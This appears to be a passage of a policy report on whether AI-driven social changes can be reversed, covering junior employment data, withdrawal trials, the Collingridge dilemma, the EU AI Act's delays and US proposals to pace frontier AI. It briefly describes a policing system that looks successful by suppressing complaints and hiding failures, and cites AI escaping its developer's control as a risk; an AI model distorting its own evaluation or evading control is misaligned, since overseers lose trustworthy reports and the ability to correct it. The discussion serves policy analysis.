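A change that AI didn't cause may still be permanent, though rules about AI would do little to prevent it. A change that outlasts its cause may still be easy to undo, and one that nobody has reversed may be reversible. If a council closed a library in 2015 and the building is still shut, the librarians may be impossible to replace, or nobody may have asked for the library to reopen.

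### Two thresholds

Hysteresis is the failure of a system to return to its old state when the cause of the change goes away. It can arise when the threshold for returning to a state is higher than the threshold for leaving it.

Suppose a software company trains graduates. While it has trainers and materials in place, the programme is worth running if the company needs at least four trainees a year. Once the company has closed the programme, reopening it is worthwhile only if the company needs at least eight a year.

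| Year | What happens | Trainees needed | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company is growing fast | 9 | Opens |
| 2 | Growth returns to normal | 6 | Running |
| 3 | An AI tool takes over junior work | 3 | Closes |
| 4 | The company drops the tool | 6 | Still closed |
| 5 | The government pays for two extra trainees | 8 | Reopens |
| 6 | The subsidy ends | 6 | Running |

The company needs six trainees in years 2, 4 and 6, but trains nobody in year 4. By then the cause of the change has gone, but the change persists. It is still cheap to reverse, because subsidising two trainees in a single year restores the programme, which then survives without help.

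The upper threshold can move. If the trainers retire, reopening the programme may take 12 trainees instead of eight, and the government would have to pay for six extra trainees instead of two. An observer who sees the programme stay shut with six trainees learns only that six are too few. Somebody has to try eight to find out that eight are enough.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems recover from small shocks more slowly as they approach a threshold. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described how researchers could use this in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). Let *a* be the share of a disturbance that remains after one month. If *a* is 0.5, a shock of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then about 1.3. If *a* is 0.9, it shrinks only to 9, 8.1 and 7.3. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so the system also fluctuates more. If the monthly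 shocks have variance σ², the system's variance is

σ²/(1 − *a*²),

or 1.3σ² when *a* is 0.5 and 5.3σ² when it is 0.9. A rise in *a* or in the variance could therefore give warning of a threshold even if nobody knows where it is.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues looked for early warning signs of change in a whole lake in Michigan. They gradually added largemouth bass to change the food web and used a nearby lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

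Social data are much less suitable, partly because the series are short. With *n* observations, the standard error of an estimate of *a* is roughly √((1 − *a*²)/*n*). A researcher needs about 126 observations before a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and 126 after it, for the rise to be twice its standard error. That is 21 years of monthly figures, and the change may be long past by the time the researcher has collected them.

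Random sampling error in a survey can also hide a slower recovery, because it makes each month's result less similar to the last. Larger shocks, such as a pandemic, raise the variance even if the system is as stable as before. When statistical agencies change their definitions or methods, the series may jump even though society has not changed.

Some systems give no such warning. In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, the lead wanders at random until one technology locks in. The lead has no normal level to return to, so there is no recovery that could slow down.

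### The QWERTY dispute

Experts can disagree about lock-in even a century later. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the standard English keyboard layout, QWERTY, to typewriters of the 1870s, whose type bars tended to jam. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. The layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists worked fast enough on it to repay the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

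Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's report had assessed its groups of typists differently and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved in the work. They put more trust in a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard. They also pointed out that QWERTY had faced many rival keyboards in its early years, and concluded that nobody had shown it to be much worse than the alternatives.

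Both sides agree that QWERTY persisted, but they disagree about how much people lost by keeping it, and so about whether switching would ever have been worthwhile. A computer user can now change the layout in a few clicks, yet most people still type on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis could take this as evidence that the gain from switching is small, while David could reply that people stay with the layout they know and find on other people's keyboards. If researchers can't settle this for a keyboard, where they can measure typing speed directly, they are unlikely to settle it quickly for a change in how people start their careers.

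### Entry-level jobs: has something changed?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that were in the records for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far AI could help with or take over their tasks.

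Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%.

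The gap has widened, but by less than some coverage suggests. The Indian Express article *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) compared the 19% with 13% a year earlier. The 13% came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The earlier gap was 15% when measured the same way as the 19%.

Part of the fall also reverses an earlier boom. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. These figures come from a longer version of the series that starts in January 2018. Even that version covers only 102 months, with the pandemic in the middle, so it is too short for the early-warning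 test.

Government records show a change in the same direction. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses data that link employers to their employees. After statistical adjustment, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries.

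The American Community Survey, a large government survey, gives a much smaller figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared its 2022 and 2024 results with their own. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data and 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey's gap could be due to chance. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, so some young people may have found work at firms the payroll data don't cover. But the Census Bureau also revised the population weights for the 2024 survey, which makes changes in employment totals less reliable.

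Unemployment figures don't point to a crisis either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined a monthly government survey up to August 2026. They compared only summers, because graduates' unemployment is always highest then, and found no significant rise in 2026. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the rise in 2026 was still not significant.

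Both results could be correct. A graduate who can't find a job as a programmer may work in a shop or return to university, and would then be counted neither as a programmer nor as unemployed. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found this pattern in the same monthly survey. Fewer young people worked in exposed clerical and customer service jobs, but unemployment among young workers in those occupations had not risen. They caution that the survey's sample for each occupation is small.

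Fewer young people now work in occupations exposed to AI in the United States, at least at larger employers. The size of the change is uncertain, and it has not produced a clear rise in graduate unemployment.

### Did AI cause it?

Some of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results are what one would expect if AI were reducing young people's employment, though the researchers don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Young people's employment fell most where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people use it to help them do the tasks themselves. The effect of automation weakened steadily with age. The fall was also steepest in the states that use AI most.

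The main rival explanation is remote work. Office workers whose jobs AI could do can usually also do those jobs from home, and managers may avoid hiring beginners whom they would have to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested both explanations on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested each separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

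Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this test on the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. Occupations that suit AI mostly also suit remote work (the rank correlation is 0.77), so small differences in measurement can shift much of the estimated effect from one cause to the other.

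Interest rates are another possible explanation. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched. The risk followed the US central bank's interest rate so closely that, once they accounted for the rate, AI exposure after the launch explained almost nothing more. But people who have never had a job can rarely claim this insurance, so the measure largely misses people who could not find a first job. Tucker estimated that interest rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the fall in early-career employment. In the payroll data, adjusting for these shocks hardly changed the result.

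Adjusting for education made more difference, cutting the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9 in the longer payroll series. This is hard to interpret because the adjustment could remove a separate cause, if the pandemic damaged young graduates' education, or part of AI's own effect, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university.

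Employers may also be hiring fewer people overall. A hiring slowdown affects new graduates more than people who can stay in their current jobs, because graduates need a job offer. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, treats the low hiring rate as a major cause of graduates' difficulties. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* tested five explanations together and, according to Higher Ed Dive, linked about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. That suggests AI plays a role, though expecting more skills from applicants is different from replacing them with AI.

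The best comparison of firms with and without AI comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official employment records. They found the same decline in early-career employment as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not cut young workers' employment any more than other workplaces.

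This is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which a firm adopts a chatbot and stops hiring juniors. It doesn't rule out every effect of AI, because the records end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Firms may also cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, a possibility Revelio Labs raises in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). Non-adopters could then hire as few juniors as adopters. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this explanation, in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do changed their beliefs but not their hiring plans.

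AI may have contributed to the fall, and the later payroll data make this more plausible than it was in 2024. But nobody has established how much of the fall is due to AI, and it could still be very little.

### Would it last, and could anyone reverse it?

None of these studies shows whether the change would outlast its cause, because AI is still improving, remote work is still common, and employers are still slow to hire. Three and a half years of lower employment could reflect either a lasting cause or a lasting effect, and these data don't show which.

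A recovery in one statistic can also mislead. Tucker reports that the hiring rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the rate now applied to fewer jobs. Suppose an industry has 100 young employees and hires 40 a year, a rate of 40%. If it shrinks to 80 young employees and hires 32 a year, the rate is still 40%, but the industry employs 20 fewer young people.

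The closest thing to a test of persistence concerns remote work. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) estimated that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment. They also studied a large American company that hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. When the offices reopened, the company went back to hiring younger workers, except on teams spread across several locations. The effect disappeared when its cause did, so this company showed no hysteresis. However, this is only one company, and its offices were closed for a limited time.

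Whether the change will last therefore depends partly on what caused it. Lambert and Schindler see their finding as grounds for optimism because managers can learn to train beginners in hybrid teams, whereas displacement by AI would call for more drastic remedies. They also cite research in which the average worker would give up about 8% of their pay to work from home, and they expect remote work to last. If managers don't learn to train people remotely, the lack of training may persist for decades, even though they could in principle fix it easily.

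Young people's choice of degree could make the change last even if employers wanted to hire again. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in four-year computer science programmes fell by 12.4% in the autumn of 2026, based on figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects data from US colleges. In *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, Rembert (2026) reports that enrolment fell by 18.4% for undergraduates and 27.1% for graduate students over two years.

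A fall of 12.4% among all undergraduates could mean a much larger fall among new ones. If the four classes had been equal in size and nobody had changed subject, the entering class would have had to shrink by about half to produce that fall. That class would graduate in 2030, so an employer that wanted more programmers that summer would find fewer applicants, whatever had happened to AI by then. The employer might then buy software instead, which would give the next group of students another reason to study something else.

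There are good reasons not to make too much of these figures yet:

- They are preliminary, cover 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse, and don't separate out international students, whose numbers have fallen for other reasons.
- The field had grown enormously. Observer's *A.I. Takes Biggest Toll on White-Collar Workers in Their 20s* (2025) reports that US computer science enrolment quadrupled between 2005 and 2023. A fall of 18.4% from that level would still leave more than three times as many students as in 2005.
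- Some students may have moved to neighbouring subjects. Fernando (2026), in *What Changing College Enrollment Trends Reveal About the Future of Work*, puts the number studying data science and analytics at nearly 80,000 in autumn 2025.

Students may also be leaving for a poor reason. Frank and colleagues compared the content of university courses with graduates' careers and found that graduates whose courses overlapped more with what AI can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release. These graduates also earned more in their first jobs if they entered occupations highly exposed to AI. Better information might persuade some students to return. A university can expand a course within a few years if it still has the lecturers, so on present evidence the fall in enrolment would slow a recovery but not prevent it.

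Nobody has reported a serious attempt to reverse the fall in junior employment, so it is also unclear whether people could do so at an acceptable cost. Some of the losses are predictable. Suppose an industry hires 80 juniors a year instead of 100 for five years. It can make up the missing 100 by hiring 120 a year for the next five, but each replacement will have five years' less experience than the person hired on time would have had. The people who weren't hired may be permanently worse off. Emanuel and colleagues note that people who start looking for work in a weak job market tend to earn less and advance more slowly afterwards.

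### Who decides that something is lost

An experienced programmer who has kept a job may think the labour market is stable when new graduates find it closed to them. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, while economists disagreed about whether it had. The graduates know how many applications they sent, but they can't see why an employer turned them down, so their answers are better evidence that they have lost opportunities than that AI is the cause.

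People can also agree that a change is happening but disagree about whether it is a loss. Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's senior research director, called the falls in computing enrolment "remarkable declines". But he had told KIOS, in *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026), that students' different choices were "a real positive". A shortage of programmers would hurt the firms that need them but benefit the remaining programmers.

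*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) gives reasons to expect such disagreements about AI in general. Younger people may give up privacy more willingly than older people, and cultures may differ greatly in how they value human autonomy. Some losses therefore have no single size that an assessor could use to calculate reversal cost.

Social change also becomes harder to recognise as time passes. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so none of them noticed the whole decline. Similarly, someone who has only ever dealt with an automated benefits office may not miss the officer who used to telephone. This may be because nothing valuable was lost and earlier generations were simply attached to what they knew, or because people can't miss what they have never had.

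Asking people whether they are satisfied can't distinguish these explanations. Letting some claimants deal with an officer for a few months and then choose would help, because they could compare the two services from experience. An agency can also record now what claimants value about its officers, before the people who remember them are gone. Both steps make a loss easier to notice, but they don't settle the political question of whose view should count most.

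### Usable indicators

The most direct indicator is an estimate of what it would take to reverse the change. A single estimate is of limited use, because the organisation making it may want to keep its AI system and can choose a low standard for what counts as restoration. A series of estimates made by the same method is more informative. If the time an agency would need to go back rises from six months to nine and then to 18, return is becoming harder, even if every figure is too low. Each estimate must also assume that other organisations are trying to go back at the same time, or it will repeat the error of the 200 benefits offices.

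Remaining human capacity is easier to measure and can give an earlier warning. In benefits offices, it is the number of people who can still decide a claim unaided and the number who can teach others to do so. Because officers on the staff list may have lost the skill, the agency could give them a sample of old claims to decide without the system and compare the results with those of earlier years. In entry-level work, it is the number of employers that still train beginners and the number of senior staff with time to teach them. Measuring capacity is more useful for detecting that a change has become hard to reverse than for proving that it would be easy to reverse, because people may not want to use the capacity that remains.

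The best evidence comes from withdrawing the AI system and seeing what happens. Suppose an office switches its system off, output falls, and staff make up half of the remaining shortfall each week, closing 90% of the gap in just over three weeks. If the office repeats the exercise two years later and staff make up only a fifth each week, closing 90% of the gap will take more than ten weeks. Ecologists look for the same slowing of recovery, but the office doesn't need decades of data because it chooses when the shock happens and knows how large it is. A withdrawal that lasts several weeks can also separate people who are out of practice from people who no longer know how to do the work, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not do.

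Trials that withdraw an AI system to test whether offices can still work without it cost money and may harm claimants who have to wait longer, so an agency would start with a few offices and a limited period. But an office that copes during such a trial may have borrowed officers from its neighbours. The agency would learn more by withdrawing the system from every office in a region at once, but that trial is the most expensive and the one managers have most reason to avoid. Trials also can't show how a whole labour market would respond, because no agency can withdraw AI from an economy to see whether employers start hiring junior staff again.

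An AI system can also distort the measurements that people use to judge it. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* describes a policing system that appears to make a community safer because it drives down complaints and hides information about failures. If people notice this only after the system has become essential, correcting it may be very difficult or even impossible. A benefits agency could similarly underestimate wrongful refusals if it measured them by counting appeals and the system made appeals harder to lodge. At least some of the evidence should therefore come from outside the system. For example, staff could phone a random sample of refused claimants and ask what happened to them.

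## Regulating in time when reversibility is uncertain

A withdrawal trial can show whether an office still copes without its AI system, but if it doesn't, the change is already hard to undo. Regulators face the same problem with any technology whose effects take years to appear. David Collingridge gave the best-known account of it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### The Collingridge dilemma

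People can prevent a technology from doing harm only if they know about the harm and can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions rarely hold at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as writing that by the time the harmful consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

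His example of early ignorance was the motor car, whose worst problem, according to a British royal commission in the early 1900s, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Cars would have been easy to regulate then because there were few of them, but the rules would have been aimed at dust.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology gets harder to control over time because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. By the time many people wanted fewer cars, families had bought houses they could reach only by car and whole towns depended on car factories, so reversal required voters' support as well as money.

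Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The two problems differ, because a legislature that could pass laws overnight would solve the pacing problem but still not know what to prohibit.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem isn't a true dilemma. This seems at least partly right, because knowledge and control both come in degrees. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* describes a trade-off between them, so there may be a period when regulators know enough to act and can still do so fairly easily. Some people also learn of problems sooner than others. For example, a case officer may notice years before a ministry does that claimants are losing their homes.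 Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* connects his work to public engagement and the role of experts in technology policy, both of which affect how early a regulator hears about such a problem.

Collingridge advised regulators to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep looking for mistakes, rather than to try harder to predict the future. Economists reason similarly when they assign a quasi-option value to keeping a choice open.

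### A sum for the time available

A regulator acts in time if

time to detect + time to make a rule + time to comply < time to lock-in,

where all the times run from the day the technology comes into use.

Suppose the 200 benefits offices that replaced their case officers with the same AI system had switched one a week, with the last switching after 200 weeks. If auditors took a year to notice the problem, the legislature took two years to pass a rule and the offices took a year to comply, the rule would take effect after 208 weeks, eight weeks after the last office had switched. In practice the rule would have to take effect even earlier, because neighbouring offices would run short of officers to lend well before the last switch.

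Nobody knows the exact time to lock-in, but it is still useful to compare an uncertain estimate of it with the time a response would take. Suppose a response takes seven years, and lock-in is equally likely to come at any point between 4 and 14 years from now. The response then has a 30% chance of being too late. Cutting the response time to five years reduces that chance to 10%.

The steps can overlap. Lawmakers can draft a rule before they know whether they will need it, and companies can prepare while the debate continues. A regulator can also delay lock-in by limiting how fast people adopt the technology. Where reversal gets harder gradually, there is no single moment of lock-in, and the deadline is the point at which reversal would require more than people are willing to give up.

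### How long the EU AI Act is taking

The EU AI Act shows how long the second and third steps can take. Its dates for high-risk systems are as follows.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for stand-alone high-risk systems | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 |
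| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems in regulated products | 87 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates come from the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus gave providers of stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and access to essential services, another 16 months. Making the rule took 39 months and complying with it will have taken 40, not counting the time the Commission needed to decide that a law was necessary.

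When the European Commission proposed the postponement, it said that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would check products. It also said that companies lacked guidance, compliance tools and harmonised standards, which are technical documents that engineers can follow to meet a legal duty. The Commission warned that these delays could raise costs and slow innovation. The EU's final text also cites the late standards. A duty to make human oversight "effective" is hard to meet if nobody has specified what an effective design looks like.

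The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Lawmakers set fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around, but the rules will take effect even if the standards are late again.

The EU took only eight months to postpone duties that had taken more than three years to agree. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the duties were due to apply. Companies that had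 prepared for August 2026 had already spent money that slower rivals could now spend later.

Whether 79 months is too long depends on the change. The Act was proposed 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The high-risk duties will start to apply five years after ChatGPT's release. An agency that starts with 100 officers and loses 15% of its officers each year would still have 34 after 79 months, and could train enough new officers to return to 100 in two years. A law that took as long as the AI Act would be in time for that agency but nearly three years late for the 200 offices. Some parts of the Act have moved faster, such as its bans on certain practices, which have applied since February 2025.

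### Texts that change within months

Non-binding texts can change much faster. Singapore revised its guidance on AI agents in May 2026 and again in June. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay on 12 September 2026, and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House 17 days later. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

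Voluntary guidance is quick to produce partly because nobody has to comply with it. However quickly it is issued, it has no effect on a company that ignores it. Such guidance helps most when organisations already want to avoid a harm but don't know how, as might be the case for a firm deploying its first AI agent.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a compromise between the two. It binds departments, but the Treasury Board can revise it without a new statute. Revisions make it harder to see whether the risks are growing, because scores from different versions of the questionnaire aren't comparable.

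### Acting early, waiting or moving in stages

People who accept the timing sum can still disagree about when to act, because they disagree about the size of its terms and which mistake is worse.

The case for acting early is that by the time a change is proven irreversible, it may be too late to prevent it. People can end an unnecessary pause after a year, but they might never regain control over AI if they lose it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Eli Lifland, who works there, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that learning to build such systems safely will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore use the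 pause to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume development only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible.

U.S. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban gives up the main advantage of a pause, which is that people can act on what they learn during it.

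Delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any pause, and their deaths will be as irreversible as any harm the pause prevents. Most of them will never know that the pause affected them, so regulators can easily overlook them when deciding whether to pause.

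One argument for waiting until harm has been demonstrated is that an early rule is likely to target the wrong thing, and may be hard to reverse once companies have paid to comply and officials have built careers on enforcing it. For example, a government that had restricted chatbots in 2024 to protect entry-level jobs for young graduates might have found that managers' reluctance to train beginners remotely was doing more of the damage. Waiting works well when harm appears gradually and people can repair it, but badly when the first proof of harm could itself be beyond repair, as it could be if an AI system escaped its developer's control.

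A third group would permit use in stages that people can revise. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the drawbacks, so they look for measures worth having either way. Each measure should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should have few downsides if the risks never appear. It should not penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone could misuse. They would set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

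Setting such thresholds requires a forecast. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the first part of the same work, describes an open-ended safety research project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%. But it adds that such data don't show when AI will be able to do all AI research by itself.

In an invented example, a technology brings benefits of €10 million a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, which would cost €300 million if nobody removed it before lock-in. At full use, the fault would show after four years, a rule would take another three, and lock-in would come after six. At half use, the fault would take five years to show, because fewer people would run into it, but lock-in would take 12.

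| Approach | Response | Lock-in | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, then a rule if harm appears | 4 + 3 = 7 years | 6 years | 10% of €300 million = €30 million |
| Half use for the first five years | 5 + 3 = 8 years | 12 years | €25 million in lost benefits |
| Full use, with a rule drafted in advance | 4 + 1 = 5 years | 6 years | The cost of preparing the rule |
| Ban | None needed | Never | €10 million a year for as long as it lasts |

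Half use is slightly better than waiting here. Waiting would be better if the chance of a fault were below 8.3%, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 10%. Drafting the rule in advance seems to involve the smallest loss, but it works only if the drafters guess the fault correctly, and Collingridge argued that they usually can't. Limiting use allows more time to deal with faults that nobody predicted, so it may be worth the larger loss.

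### Who has to prove what

A rule that lets a government stop something must also settle what the government has to show first. Uncertainty delays a system if the developer must prove it is safe, but lets it go ahead if the government must prove it is dangerous.

On 16 October 2026, Politico revealed a draft US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill puts most of the burden on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the companies, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't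 depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

The word "imminent" matters most for irreversibility. Suppose a harm from a model's use would become irreversible in three years, and a response would take four. The government would already be a year late, but a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent. The bill also wouldn't cover gradual changes in jobs, skills or institutions, since none of them is a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape.

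The level of proof matters too. If halting a model would cost $20 million and prevent a loss of $1 billion, a halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 2%. A judge who required disaster to be more likely than not would refuse a halt at 40%, even though the expected loss would be 20 times the cost of halting, while a judge who required only a credible risk might allow one at 2%. The result would therefore depend heavily on how courts interpreted "risk", and the companies would hold most of the evidence.

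A serious argument for making the government go to court is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI observed in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The News International reports in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that US export controls stopped access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, and that access resumed on 1 July. The episode shows that a government can act within days when it doesn't have to persuade a judge first, which would be valuable in a real emergency but dangerous in a political quarrel.

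Bullock still considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, on emergency shutdowns and the power to make detailed rules. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic seemed to worry more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't contain everything the company would like to see in law. He said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Mowshowitz reproduces his account in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

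Amodei's second essay, six weeks later, proposed giving the government more power. The government could use a defined administrative process to block releases, training and internal use that presented an unacceptable risk. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further the same day, suggesting that developers should bear the burden of proving their safeguards before their systems cross the next threshold of capability.

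Lifland supports giving the government a power to block, but doubts that this would avoid contested judgements, because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can check compliance by measuring that use, without first having to show that the research is dangerous. But a cap also restricts harmless research.

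### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's other proposal was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. AI companies already use models this way to some extent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei worries about the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without people understanding or intervening.

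He would make companies wait before they used a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. This would delay lock-in and give testing and rule-making more time to catch up. Nobody would have to prove danger, because the wait would start whenever a new model was much more capable than the last.

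The AI Futures Project has modelled how much time such measures would gain. Lifland reports the median results and cautions that the estimates are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

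The first row generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Companies could claim that a new model is only slightly better than the old one, and the wait would then gain less.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. His estimate is about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

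WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers the delay substantial because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. He and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay may be a large sacrifice for a company in a close race and still give the rest of the world very little extra time, since the danger depends on the whole field's research.

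The proposal also falls short of Amodei's own goal. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A wait that gains two months provides at most a sixth of that time. An agency could lengthen the wait, and Amodei also wants the government to block models whose safety measures don't keep up with their capabilities. Most of the extra year would have to come from these two powers.

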